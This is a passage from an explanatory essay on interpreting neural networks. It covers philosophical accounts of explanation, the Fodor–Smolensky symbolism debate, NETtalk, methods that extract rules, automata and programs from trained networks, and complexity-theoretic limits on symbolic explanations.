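If the pixels add up to less than 1, h2 is off and y = x1 + x2. If they add up to more than 1, y = 2 − x1 − x2. Making a pixel brighter therefore raises the output for a dark image and lowers it for a bright one, so someone who has an exact derivation for one photograph can still be wrong about the next. The formula for the mole has the same limitation, and it contains only weights for pixels, with no term for a ruler or a mole.

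A mechanist wants to know which features produced the label. Dermatologists check moles using the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Artificial intelligence* mentions SemanticLens, a method that tries to identify the function of every unit in a network, so that engineers can check whether a skin-cancer model follows that rule. If engineers find a feature for rulers in this network, they can switch it off and see whether the label changes. They can also copy it into a run with a harmless mole and see whether the network labels that mole as melanoma.

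Mach would ask for the most compact rule that fits the network's labels. Van Fraassen would first ask which question we are asking. A patient may want to know why the network flagged this mole and not the one beside it. If both moles are next to the ruler, the ruler can't explain the difference. An engineer may want to know why the network flagged the mole in this photograph but not in one taken without a ruler.

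| Stance | What it asks for | What it accepts as an answer | View of unobserved internal features | Verdict on the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positivist, after Hempel | A derivation of the label from laws and facts | The pixels, the weights and the arithmetic, if one of the premises is a law | They may appear in the premises if we can test the claims about them | Explained, if the weights or the physics of the computer supply a law |
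| Mechanist | The parts that produced the label, and how | Features and connections that pass interventions | Real parts, once experiments show what they do | Explainable, but not explained until somebody does the experiments |
| Sceptic about all explanation | An accurate and economical description | A rule that fits the labels or, for van Fraassen, an answer to a particular why-question | Shorthand for recorded activity (Mach), or a matter for neutrality (van Fraassen) | Nothing is missing once the description is good enough |
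| Sceptic about networks | A true account that gives the parts definite roles | Nothing so far, though Páez accepts a surrogate as a means to understanding | Unjustified until somebody interprets them (Green), or too entangled to isolate (Grimsley) | Not explained |

Suppose that doctors in one hospital nearly always put a ruler next to moles with an irregular border. "The network labels moles with irregular borders as melanoma" and "the network labels moles next to rulers as melanoma" may then fit the hospital's photographs equally well, but they give different predictions for an irregular mole that a patient photographs at home without a ruler. The network's label for that photograph is observable, so van Fraassen also needs a description that predicts it correctly. The quickest way to find one is to crop out the ruler or silence the feature that responds to it, as a mechanist would. Van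 Fraassen and the mechanist would run the same experiments and agree about what the network will do next, but the mechanist would also say that the experiments had shown why the network labels moles as it does.

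## Can what a network has learned be restated in rules and symbols?

We can describe what the XOR network does in plain English, as "one or the other, but not both", without mentioning its weights. Some researchers think that any network able to reason must have a description of this kind, while others think that such descriptions are always approximate. Computer scientists have written programs that try to produce these descriptions automatically, so we can measure how well they match the network.

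### What is a symbol system?

In 1976 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that being a "physical symbol system" is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. As Verschure explains in *Connectionist explanation*, a symbol in such a system is a physical pattern that stands for something. Symbols combine into expressions, which stay in a memory until an operator changes them. Operators take symbols or expressions and produce new ones, and a control component reads expressions and carries out the processes they stand for.

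A symbol system could compute XOR by storing the expression "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)". For the input (1, 0), it would substitute the values, reduce the expression to "1 and not 0", and output 1. To make it compute something else, we would only have to change the expression.

The hand-made XOR network computes the same function, but it isn't a symbol system in this sense because it has no memory and none of its parts reads an expression. So a network can have an exact symbolic account without manipulating symbols, just as an equation can describe a planet's orbit without the planet solving it.

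### The dispute of 1988

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks matter to psychology at most as a way of building symbol systems, much as transistors are a way of building computers. Their best-known argument is that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbol system explains this easily, because the two expressions have the same parts in a different order. But we could wire a network to represent only one of these thoughts, so we still need to explain why people never have one ability without the other. If the reason is that the network builds its states from reusable parts, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it implements a symbol system, and that the symbol system is what explains the pattern.

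In the same year, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued instead that a symbol is a pattern of activity over many units. Each unit takes part in many such patterns and doesn't stand for any concept on its own. On this view, rules about symbols are useful approximations. Smolensky compared them to classical mechanics, which describes the motion of large bodies well, although only quantum mechanics describes it completely.

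The two XOR networks fit these views to different degrees. In the hand-made network, h1 and h2 correspond to parts of the stored expression ("x1 or x2" and "x1 and x2"), so Fodor and Pylyshyn could reasonably call it an implementation. The rule is only approximately true of the trained network. Both networks also respond to inputs that the rule "one or the other, but not both" doesn't cover, such as inputs that are half on. If both inputs are 0.5, the hand-made network outputs 1 and the trained one 0.88, the same as when one input is on and the other off, because only the sum of the inputs matters.

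Smolensky's comparison is informative only if we know where the approximation fails. Physicists can calculate when classical mechanics will fail and by how much, but researchers usually have to measure how closely a symbolic account matches a trained network. They call the result fidelity. In the simplest case, it is the share of inputs for which the two give the same answer. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct.

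### Where did NETtalk's vowels come from?

Supporters of Smolensky's view often pointed to NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1986 to pronounce English text. It reads seven characters at a time through 203 input units, 29 for each character. In each group of 29, one unit turns on to show which letter, punctuation mark or word boundary is in that position. The network has to pronounce the middle character and uses the other six as context, because a "c", for instance, sounds different in "cat" and "city". A layer of hidden units connects the inputs to 26 output units. Twenty-three of these stand for articulatory features, such as whether the lips or the teeth shape the sound, and three stand for stress and syllable boundaries.

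NETtalk was trained on text paired with the correct features. Verschure reports that it scored 95% after training with 50,000 words, and 78% on new words. Rosenberg and Sejnowski then grouped the input patterns by the hidden activity they produced, and found two main groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. Networks that started with different weights ended up with similar groups. Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski wrote in 1989 that nobody had programmed this organisation into the network and that "it is found by the network".

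Verschure checked this claim by sorting the output codes in the training data into vowels and consonants. The first sound in "bet" is coded as stop, labial, voiced, and the first sound in "debt" as stop, alveolar, voiced, so they share two of their three features. The vowel in "Pete" is coded as front, high, tensed, and shares no features with either. Of the 24 features in his tables, only eight occur in both vowels and consonants, and each of those occurs almost entirely in one group. "Voiced", for example, appears in the codes of 21 consonants and one vowel.

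So a network that learns to produce these codes has to treat vowels and consonants differently. The codes came from DECtalk, a commercial speech program based on symbolic rules. Verschure concludes that NETtalk's designers had supplied the distinction and then mistaken it for something the network had discovered. In his view, models like NETtalk only translate a designer's symbolic description of a task into weights.

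Verschure contrasts NETtalk with a network that Paul Gorman and Sejnowski trained to tell whether a sonar echo came from a rock or a metal cylinder. The network had 24 hidden units and reached 99.8% accuracy. Its inputs were measurements of the echo's spectrum, which nobody had coded in symbols beforehand. Gorman and Sejnowski hoped to label the hidden units, but found that a single unit could encode several features and even several strategies at once. Verschure takes this as evidence that symbols come out of a network only if somebody has put them in.

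Other philosophers had looked for a new kind of representation in the weights. Verschure replied with a toy model of Donald Duck's memory. It has eight units and represents each of Donald's three nephews as a pattern of eight values, each +1 or −1. After 150 rounds of training, the three main directions in the table of weights matched the three patterns, except that one had all its signs reversed. Verschure concludes that the weights contain only what he put in. The match is this close because his patterns are at right angles to one another. If they overlapped, the main directions would usually be mixtures of the patterns, and the original patterns would be harder to recover.

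Verschure is right that the codes explain NETtalk's two groups better than any discovery by the network does. This could be tested further by giving each sound an arbitrary code and seeing whether the groups still form. But his general conclusion is too strong. In the family-tree network of Rumelhart and colleagues, each person had a separate input unit, so no person's code included a generation or a nationality, but hidden units came to track both. The network that learned to add on a clock face also received its numbers as arbitrary symbols. In both cases, the organisation came from how the facts chosen by the designers fit together.

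Verschure also suggests that researchers could find such regularities more efficiently by analysing the training data directly. That may be true if they want to learn about English pronunciation, but the analysis wouldn't show which of several possible methods a given network uses.

### What do the symbols mean?

A symbolic account needs symbols with stated meanings, and a network's activations don't come with any. We have been reading 1 as "on" or "true", but nothing inside the hand-made network makes this reading more correct than reading 0 as "true". If we read 0 as "true", the output is true when both inputs are true or both are false, so the same network computes "if and only if". The unit h1, which we called "or", becomes "and", and h2 becomes "or".

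Symbol systems have the same difficulty. An ordinary program's symbols get their meaning from their relations to other symbols and from the people who use the program. In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad, building on an argument by the philosopher John Searle, wrote that the meaning of such symbols is "parasitic on" the meanings in our heads. He asked how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, and called this the symbol grounding problem. According to Verschure, Newell admitted that his approach assumes that symbols have meaning and doesn't explain it.

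One proposal is to connect the symbols to sensors. *Dynamic Symbol Grounding, State Construction and the Problem of Teleology* (Prem, 1995) describes a typical design, in which a Kohonen map sorts sensor readings into categories and a second network learns a name for each category from a teacher. Prem built such a system and showed it a repeating sequence of small images, with up to a quarter of each image distorted. It learned to name the images and to predict which name would come next.

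One image appeared twice in the sequence. He next used back-propagation to train a network to tell its first appearance from its second, and took his categories from the network's hidden activity. The hidden units had kept little information beyond what the task needed. As a result, the names for the images no longer fit the categories, at least when he allowed only a few, and he could attach only names that matched the task, such as "second appearance".

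Prem doubts that systems like his solve the philosophical problem, and thinks they just build a formal model of their surroundings automatically. But his experiment suggests a limit on restating a network in words. Although we can choose what to call a pattern of activity, the network may not have a pattern for every word we want to use.

### Questioning the network from outside

The simplest way to get a symbolic account is to treat the network as a black box and record its outputs for many inputs. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* does this with TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a network. Each node in the tree can test whether at least m of n conditions are true. The hidden units of the hand-made XOR network compute tests of this kind, since h1 checks whether at least one of the two inputs is active (m = 1) and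 h2 checks whether both are (m = 2).

An ordinary tree-building program runs out of data as the tree grows, because fewer training examples reach each new branch. TREPAN avoids this by generating more cases. To choose a question for patients over 60 with chest pain, for example, it creates imaginary patients who fit that description, draws their other details at random from the ranges in the data, and runs the network on them. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose a question.

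To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN multiplies the share of cases that reach a branch by the share of those that the tree gets wrong, where "wrong" means different from the network. A branch that 40% of cases reach, with 10% of them wrong, scores 0.04. One that 10% reach, with half of them wrong, scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first. Craven and Shavlik stopped each tree at 15 questions and compared it with the network and with a tree that a standard program, C4.5, had learned directly from the data:

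| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity | Average questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Recognising promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Finding protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Classifying members of Congress by their votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

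On all four tasks, the extracted tree was more accurate than the C4.5 tree. For protein-coding DNA, it was also far smaller, with 10 questions against 155 for C4.5. So imitating a network can be a better way to find a short rule than studying the data directly.

The promoter results show why we shouldn't confuse accuracy with fidelity. A promoter is a stretch of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. Each sequence either is a promoter or isn't, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagreed on 14.3% of the sequences, and the network was 3 points more accurate than the tree. The tree was therefore right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of sequences, while the reverse was true of nearly 9%. The tree's correct answers on that 6% help a biologist who wants to find promoters, but they make the tree a less faithful description of the network.

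TREPAN also never looks inside the network, so it would produce the same tree for the counting and comparing XOR networks.

### Turning a recurrent network into a state machine

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, at each step. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has only a fixed number of states. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Reading a 1 switches the state and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged, so on strings of length two the automaton computes XOR.

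Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L*, a 1987 learning algorithm that needs a teacher to determine whether a string belongs to the language (the set of strings to accept) and whether an automaton proposed by the algorithm is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a string that shows this.

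Suppose the teacher is a network that has learned to accept strings with an odd number of 1s. L* queries the network on the empty string and "0", which it rejects, and "1", which it accepts, so the automaton needs at least two states. The network also accepts "10" and rejects "11", which is consistent with a 0 leaving the state unchanged and a second 1 returning the automaton to its start state. After these five queries, L* proposes the correct two-state automaton.

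We can check whether a string belongs to the language by running the network on it. Checking a whole automaton is harder because there are infinitely many strings, and Weiss and colleagues considered an exact check probably intractable. Instead, they divided the space of hidden states into regions and treated each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton, which they compared with the one L* had proposed. When the two automata disagreed on a string, the researchers ran the network on it to see which was right. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* used the string as a counterexample to build a new one, and if the rough automaton was wrong, the researchers split one of its regions.

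This method recovered the correct automaton, in under two seconds each time, from networks trained on seven standard small languages. When networks were trained on random languages that require ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with them on at least 99.8% of test strings on average, including strings of 1,000 symbols.

Results were more mixed for a network that had learned to recognise balanced brackets. L* proposed an automaton that handled brackets nested up to a certain depth, and each counterexample typically raised that limit by one, until it reached eight. No finite automaton can handle every depth, because it would need new states for each level. A programmer would use a counter instead. So the best short account of a network may be one that our chosen symbolic language cannot express, and automata that keep growing can be a sign of this.

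Another network had learned to recognise simple e-mail addresses, and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found errors that this testing had missed, such as the network accepting "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the method found no small automaton that fitted the network. After nearly three minutes, L* produced one with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to describe.

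### Equations from the parts of a network

Another approach is to replace parts of the network with formulas. Symbolic regression programs search through combinations of operations, such as addition, division and powers, for a short formula that fits some data. The search quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made the search smaller by training a network with separate parts and finding a formula for each. If a relationship combines two formulas with a billion candidates each, a direct search has to consider a billion times a billion pairs, but two searches of a billion are enough if a network has already learned each part separately.

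Researchers trained a graph network to predict how particles accelerate. One part of the network computes a "message" for each pair of particles, and another adds up the messages each particle receives and computes its acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where we add up the forces on a body and divide by its mass. But the messages don't have to be forces, and in a standard network with 100 numbers per message they weren't. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, the true forces accounted for about 3% of the variation in the main message numbers. When the researchers added a penalty for large messages, this rose to nearly 100%.

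Symbolic regression then gave a formula for one of these numbers, which we can simplify to roughly

(0.60·Δx + 1.36·Δy)(1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and r is the straight-line distance. The message is zero when r is 1, which was the springs' natural length, and it grows as a spring stretches. This is the correct spring law, except that the network measures force along a tilted axis instead of horizontally or vertically. Any axis would do equally well for prediction, so the researchers had expected the messages to be rotated in this way.

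The method didn't always work. For charged particles in two dimensions, the penalty produced messages almost unrelated to the forces, while limiting each message to two numbers gave a match of about 95%.

In these cases the researchers already knew the law, but they didn't know one for their next problem, predicting how dense a clump of simulated dark matter is from the clumps around it. The formula extracted from the network had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists had designed by hand. In a further test, the researchers held back the densest fifth of the clumps during training. On the training clumps, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the held-back clumps, the network's error rose to 0.142, but the formula's was only 0.089.

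The formula is therefore a better theory of dark matter than the network it came from, but for the same reason it describes the network poorly outside the training data. The average errors of the formula and the network differ there by about 0.053, so their predictions must differ by at least that much on average. This difference doesn't matter to a physicist who wants a theory of dark matter, but an engineer who relies on the formula to predict when the network will fail will underestimate how often it fails.

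### From hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted whole programs. Their method, MIPS, looks for the smallest recurrent network that learns a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the outputs, looks for discrete values in the hidden states, and searches for short formulas that describe how those values change. Finally, it writes the formulas as a Python program.

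The step from continuous activations to discrete values is the crucial one. If a hidden unit only ever takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5. We can write the values as 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5, and treat the unit as storing the whole number k. In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which the method interpreted as two bits. The resulting program uses one bit for the output and the other for the carry:

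next output = carry XOR first digit XOR second digit

next carry = 1 if at least two of these three are 1, and otherwise 0

This is how schoolchildren add, except in base two. The researchers also used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, which no amount of testing could show. The proof is about the program and applies to the network only as far as the two match.

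MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 and failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The researchers had already discarded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in each of MIPS's 30 failures, a network had learned the task but MIPS couldn't turn what it had learned into a program. Some networks had hidden states too noisy to sort into whole numbers. Others, such as those that had to find the most common number in a list, seemed to store information in continuous values rather than discrete states.

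Even an exact program can be hard to read. For adding the last five numbers in a list, one version of the extracted program starts with variables set to 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and updates them with formulas such as −b + c + 190. Another version, made simpler by cleaning up the network's weights, stores the last five numbers and adds them up. Michaud and colleagues could have reported perfect accuracy for either version, but only the second helps a person understand what the network is doing.

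### Decompiling a transformer

Most of this work used recurrent networks or networks with parts designed for physics, but today's language models are transformers. In a transformer, each position in a text has its own list of numbers. Attention heads give each position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and hidden units then transform each list separately. In 2021 researchers designed a small programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond to these steps.

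Turning a program into a network is easier than recovering a program from a network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes how researchers can compile a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Because they know the correct explanation of the resulting network in advance, they can use it to test methods of interpretation. Others restrict training so that the finished weights always correspond to a valid program. Neither approach shows whether a transformer trained in the usual way contains a program as short as these.

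In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tested this on small transformers with the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They first translated the whole network into a version of RASP, with a separate variable for each path information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if fixed linear operations can replace the steps that rescale each layer's activations. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network became a 56-line program, and a four-layer network became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

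They then remove every part of the program that hardly affects the predictions and, wherever they can, replace tables of learned numbers with simple operations such as "look at the previous position". Both programs shrank to three lines. Each program spreads attention evenly over the string to find each character's share, then outputs the character with the largest share. For "bacaa", the shares are 3/5 for a and 1/5 each for b and c, so the output is a.

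Another extracted program copies a string in which no character repeats. At each position, it records the character that came just before. To continue the copy, it finds the position whose preceding character matches the one it has just written, and outputs the character there. For example, when it copies "dbc" and has just written "b", it finds the "c" that follows "b" in the original. Researchers had already found attention heads that work this way, called induction heads, in real language models.

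A third program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It uses the special marker at the start of the string to count how many brackets are open. The marker appears only once, so its share of the string equals one bracket's share. If the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by three times the marker's share, three brackets are open. The program allows another opening bracket as long as the excess is below four times the marker's share.

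The researchers counted a decompilation as successful if, for at least 90% of inputs, the program and the network made the same prediction at every position that mattered. They trained the networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols, then tested whether they could handle strings of up to 150. Decompilation succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where networks passed this test, and on nine of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed on all six tasks and languages where the networks didn't pass.

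This is stronger evidence than a matching decision tree, because the program consists of paths from the network itself and the researchers tested which of those paths the network needs. Huang and colleagues attribute the method's failures to the networks, which probably rely on shortcuts that no short program can express. That is plausible, because the failures correlate closely with poor performance on longer strings. But the method also failed on five languages that the networks had learned well enough to handle longer strings, so a failure doesn't by itself show that no short program exists. Earlier researchers also thought that networks had no simple method for modular multiplication, until someone found one by ordering the numbers differently.

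### When does extraction work?

In nearly all the best results, somebody could have written the rule before training the network. The adder, the spring law and the bracket counter are all in textbooks, so researchers can choose a suitable symbolic language in advance and recognise the answer when they see it. The dark matter result is the main exception, but even there the researchers built the network around the assumption that nearby clumps contribute separately and their effects add up.

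The inputs were also digits, brackets, masses and distances, which had clear meanings from the start, so a rule extracted about them needed little interpretation. Verschure's point about NETtalk applies to these successes too. The researchers found new structure in the networks, but they described it in a vocabulary that people had supplied. The pixels of a photograph don't come with such a vocabulary.

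Extracting a rule also depends on how well the network has learned it. The e-mail address network had a perfect test score but had learned something more complicated than the rule for addresses, and Huang and colleagues had no success with networks that couldn't handle longer strings. But learning a task perfectly isn't enough, as MIPS's 30 failures show. The network also has to store its intermediate results in a form the method can recognise.

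Unlike all of these, heart disease has no known short, exact rule for diagnosing it. TREPAN's tree of about 12 questions still matched the network on 94% of patients. That may be enough to show a doctor roughly what the network relies on, but it isn't enough to predict the network's answer for a particular patient with confidence.

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They find it more plausible that a model contains short programs for particular tasks, as the induction heads suggest. To extract one, researchers would have to separate it from everything else the model does with the same units. When Huang and colleagues published their method, nobody had tried it on a large language model.

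## What limits a symbolic account of a learned model?

When researchers fail to turn a network into a short program, they usually can't tell whether one exists. The network may have learned something no short account could capture, or the researchers may have used the wrong method or vocabulary. We can see how much the vocabulary matters by starting with a network whose rule we already know.

### One task in two vocabularies

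With the counting scheme that Rumelhart and colleagues described, we can extend the hand-made XOR network to any number of inputs, n, so that it reports whether an odd number of them are on. It has n hidden units, and unit number k comes on when at least k inputs are on:

hk = step(x1 + x2 + … + xn − k + 0.5)

y = step(h1 − h2 + h3 − … − 0.5)

With two inputs, this is the XOR network again. If three of the five inputs are on, then h1, h2 and h3 are on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the output is on. If a fourth input comes on, h4 also comes on and lowers the sum to 0, so the output goes off.

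Suppose we describe this network with rules such as "x1 and not x2 and not x3", joined by "or". For three inputs we need four rules, one for each case where a single input is on and one for the case where all three are on. Every rule must include every input, because switching an omitted input would turn an odd count into an even one and the rule would still apply. Each rule therefore matches only one input pattern, and n inputs require 2^(n−1) rules. For 20 inputs that is 524,288 rules, while the network has 20 hidden units.

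Accepting some errors hardly shortens this list. Dropping half of the rules makes the list wrong about a quarter of all input patterns, and being right about 99% of them still requires about 514,000 rules.

A network that detects whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are active can be described in one short sentence, but describing it with rules built from "and", "or" and "not" takes about half a million rules. A decision tree that can test whether at least m inputs are active, as TREPAN's trees can, needs 20 tests. The half-million rules therefore show only that "and", "or" and "not" suit this task badly. A researcher with no other vocabulary would wrongly conclude that the network has no simple description.

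### How short can an exact account be?

A better vocabulary can't shorten the description of every function. Twenty binary inputs have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so a table of a yes-or-no function's answers takes 1,048,576 bits, one for each combination. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) points out that at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs have k bits or fewer. So in any programming language, fewer than one in 1,000 of these functions has a program more than ten bits shorter than its table. But trained networks aren't a random sample of functions. They learn from data that contain patterns, so many of them may have much shorter descriptions.

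Rao measures an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. He proves that an explanation with lower complexity than the network's function must disagree with the network on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation's program would also compute the network's function, and it would be shorter than the shortest program that does so.

The theorem is weaker than it may seem, because it doesn't compare an explanation's length with the number of weights. The odd-or-even network for 1,000 inputs has about a million weights, but a one-line program computes the same function without error. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find out how far a given network could be shortened, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. It guarantees only one disagreement between the explanation and the network, which may be on an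 input that never occurs. Even for a function with no pattern, a program that stores half of the table and always guesses "off" for the rest will be right about 75% of the time.

Rao also works out an upper limit on the length of an explanation when the network's output changes smoothly. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, the output never changes faster than the inputs do, and we want to predict the output to within 0.1. We can divide the space of inputs into cells and record one output for each. This takes 64 cells for two inputs and about a trillion for ten. An explanation can be much shorter than this limit. For example, the average of ten inputs meets the same conditions, and we can describe it in a few words.

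Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the network performs. They prove that four things can't all hold together: a complex task, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. By complete faithfulness they mean that a fixed program could recover every output probability from the explanation, to any precision. Leaving out a small correction and a constant, their inequality for a question x and its correct answer y is

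−log Q(y | x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y | x)

Q(y | x) is the probability the network gives to the answer y for the question x, so −log Q is small when the network is confident and right. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns the question into the answer. The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation, together with a code of about −log Q bits that picks the answer out of the network's distribution, amounts to such a program.

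For a single question, the theorem sets only a low minimum length for an explanation. The shortest program for an answer is never much longer than the answer itself, so the minimum for a one-page answer is not much more than a page. The minimum can be much larger when one explanation must cover many questions. Suppose a network has memorised a million seven-digit phone numbers that follow no pattern. Each number contains about 23 bits of information, so a completely faithful explanation needs about 23 million bits, roughly as many as a list of the numbers themselves. This makes precise Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons and clowns.

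If a network's answers are uncertain, the explanation can be short even when the answers are complex. "Each flip is heads with a probability of one half" completely describes a network that simulates coin flips, although most sequences of flips have no short program. Suzuki and Wang show that uncertain answers don't always have a short explanation. But they can't calculate how complex ordinary language is, so they only hypothesize that no short program produces it. Their evidence is that programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived.

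They conclude that we should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a network's behaviour that matter for an application. The theorem supports giving up complete faithfulness for tasks with a lot to memorise. It doesn't show how much we lose by giving up a little faithfulness, which Suzuki and Wang leave to future work.

### The cost of finding the rules

A short symbolic account of a model may exist but take too long to find. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most experts think there is none. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) shows that extracting rules from neural networks is NP-hard in many cases, and that extracting them directly from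 data is too.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) studies a more modest task, finding the smallest sufficient reason for an output. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. If a network computes "or" and receives (1, 0), the first input's value is a sufficient reason for the output. If a network computes whether an odd number of inputs are on, only the full set of input values is a sufficient reason.

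For a single threshold unit, it is easy to find a smallest sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. Take y = step(5x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 + x4 − 6.5) with all four inputs on. We fix the inputs in order of weight, largest first, and assume the rest are off, which is the worst case. Fixing x1 guarantees a total of only 5 − 6.5 = −1.5, but fixing x2 as well guarantees 1.5, so x1 and x2 together are a smallest sufficient reason.

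Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that Barceló and colleagues proved it Σ2P-hard for networks. In a tree, we can quickly check whether a proposed set of inputs is sufficient by following the branches that remain open, so only the search is hard. In a network, even the check may require trying every setting of the other inputs, and 100 on/off inputs have about 10^30 settings.

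Allowing exceptions doesn't make the problem easier if we want an exact answer. *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that Wäldchen and colleagues studied sets of inputs that determine the output with a given probability rather than with certainty. For classifiers written as logical formulas, they showed that finding the best such set is in a class of problems thought to be even harder, because it requires counting the exceptions.

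These worst-case proofs show that no fast method works for every network (if the usual assumptions in computer science are right), but the hardest networks may be artificial ones that training never produces. Golea's result about data is a reason not to be too discouraged, since programs such as C4.5 routinely learn useful rules from data without finding the best possible ones. We can also estimate a probability by sampling. With 10,000 random settings of the other inputs, the share that leave the output unchanged will usually be within one percentage point of the true figure, however many inputs there are.

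Weiss and colleagues' approximate method for extracting automata quickly found the right automaton for seven small languages, although an exact check is probably intractable. But it found no small automaton for the e-mail network, and we can't determine from a worst-case theorem whether the method missed one or none exists. Unlike an exact check, sampling will probably miss an exception that occurs once in a billion inputs, and an attacker may be looking for that exception.

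### Who decides what counts as a state?

To extract an automaton from a recurrent network, researchers must decide which of the network's hidden states to treat as the same. Kolen (1994), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that this choice can give the illusion of a finite automaton. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Many researchers instead grouped hidden states that were close together, but states that start close together don't always stay close.

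One of Kolen's examples is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and drops anything before the decimal point, so 0.6 becomes 0.2. It produces A when it is below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 2/3, and C above 2/3. Runs starting from 0.300 and 0.301 both produce A, B, A, B, C, B, A, B, but then the first produces C and the second produces A. An extraction method that treats the two starting points as one state will find a state whose future seems random, although the system is deterministic. Dividing the range 1,000 times more finely postpones the problem by only about ten steps.

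Kolen showed that a recurrent network with three hidden units can do the same. He started it from 1,000 states within 0.01 of one another. Their outputs first differed at the seventh step, when some gave A and others gave B. By the fiftieth step, the states had spread over the whole range the network can reach.

Kolen and Jordan Pollack argued that even the type of machine we find can depend on how we observe the system. Suppose we watch a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and, at regular intervals, write r if it is on the right and l if it is on the left. A wheel that turns once every 12 observations might give rrrrrrllllll, and a slower wheel would give longer runs. The sequences from wheels of every speed form a language in which each run of r's is followed by a run of l's of about the same length.

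As with nested brackets, no finite automaton can recognise this language, but a machine with a stack can. A stack is a pile of stored symbols that the machine can reach only from the top. The machine adds a symbol for every r and removes one for every l. If we divide each wheel into three regions instead of two, the first wheel gives rrrrccccllll, and one stack is no longer enough. Matching the c's to the r's empties the stack, so the machine has nothing left to compare with the l's. The wheels are the same, but the language they seem to produce now belongs to a more complex class.

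The complexity in this example comes from pooling wheels of all speeds, so the example is weaker evidence against symbolic accounts than it looks. A single wheel that turns once every 12 observations needs only a 12-state automaton, whether we use two regions or three. We could therefore describe each system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the collection.

The wheel also has no task, so nothing favours one way of dividing it over another. A trained network usually has outputs, which limit how we can divide its hidden states. If two states lead to different outputs after the same further input, we have to separate them. Weiss and colleagues used this principle to decide when to split a region. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) obtained faithful automata for networks trained on each language in a standard benchmark,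 so an extracted automaton isn't always an illusion.

Some networks pull nearby states together. Suppose a hidden unit's next value is tanh(3s), where s is its present value and tanh is a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. After three steps, starting values of 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.992 and 0.994. Every value above 0 ends up near 1 and every value below 0 ends up near −1, so the dividing line at 0 comes from the unit's behavior, not just our choice. Researchers can look for this by nudging a network's hidden state and checking whether it returns.

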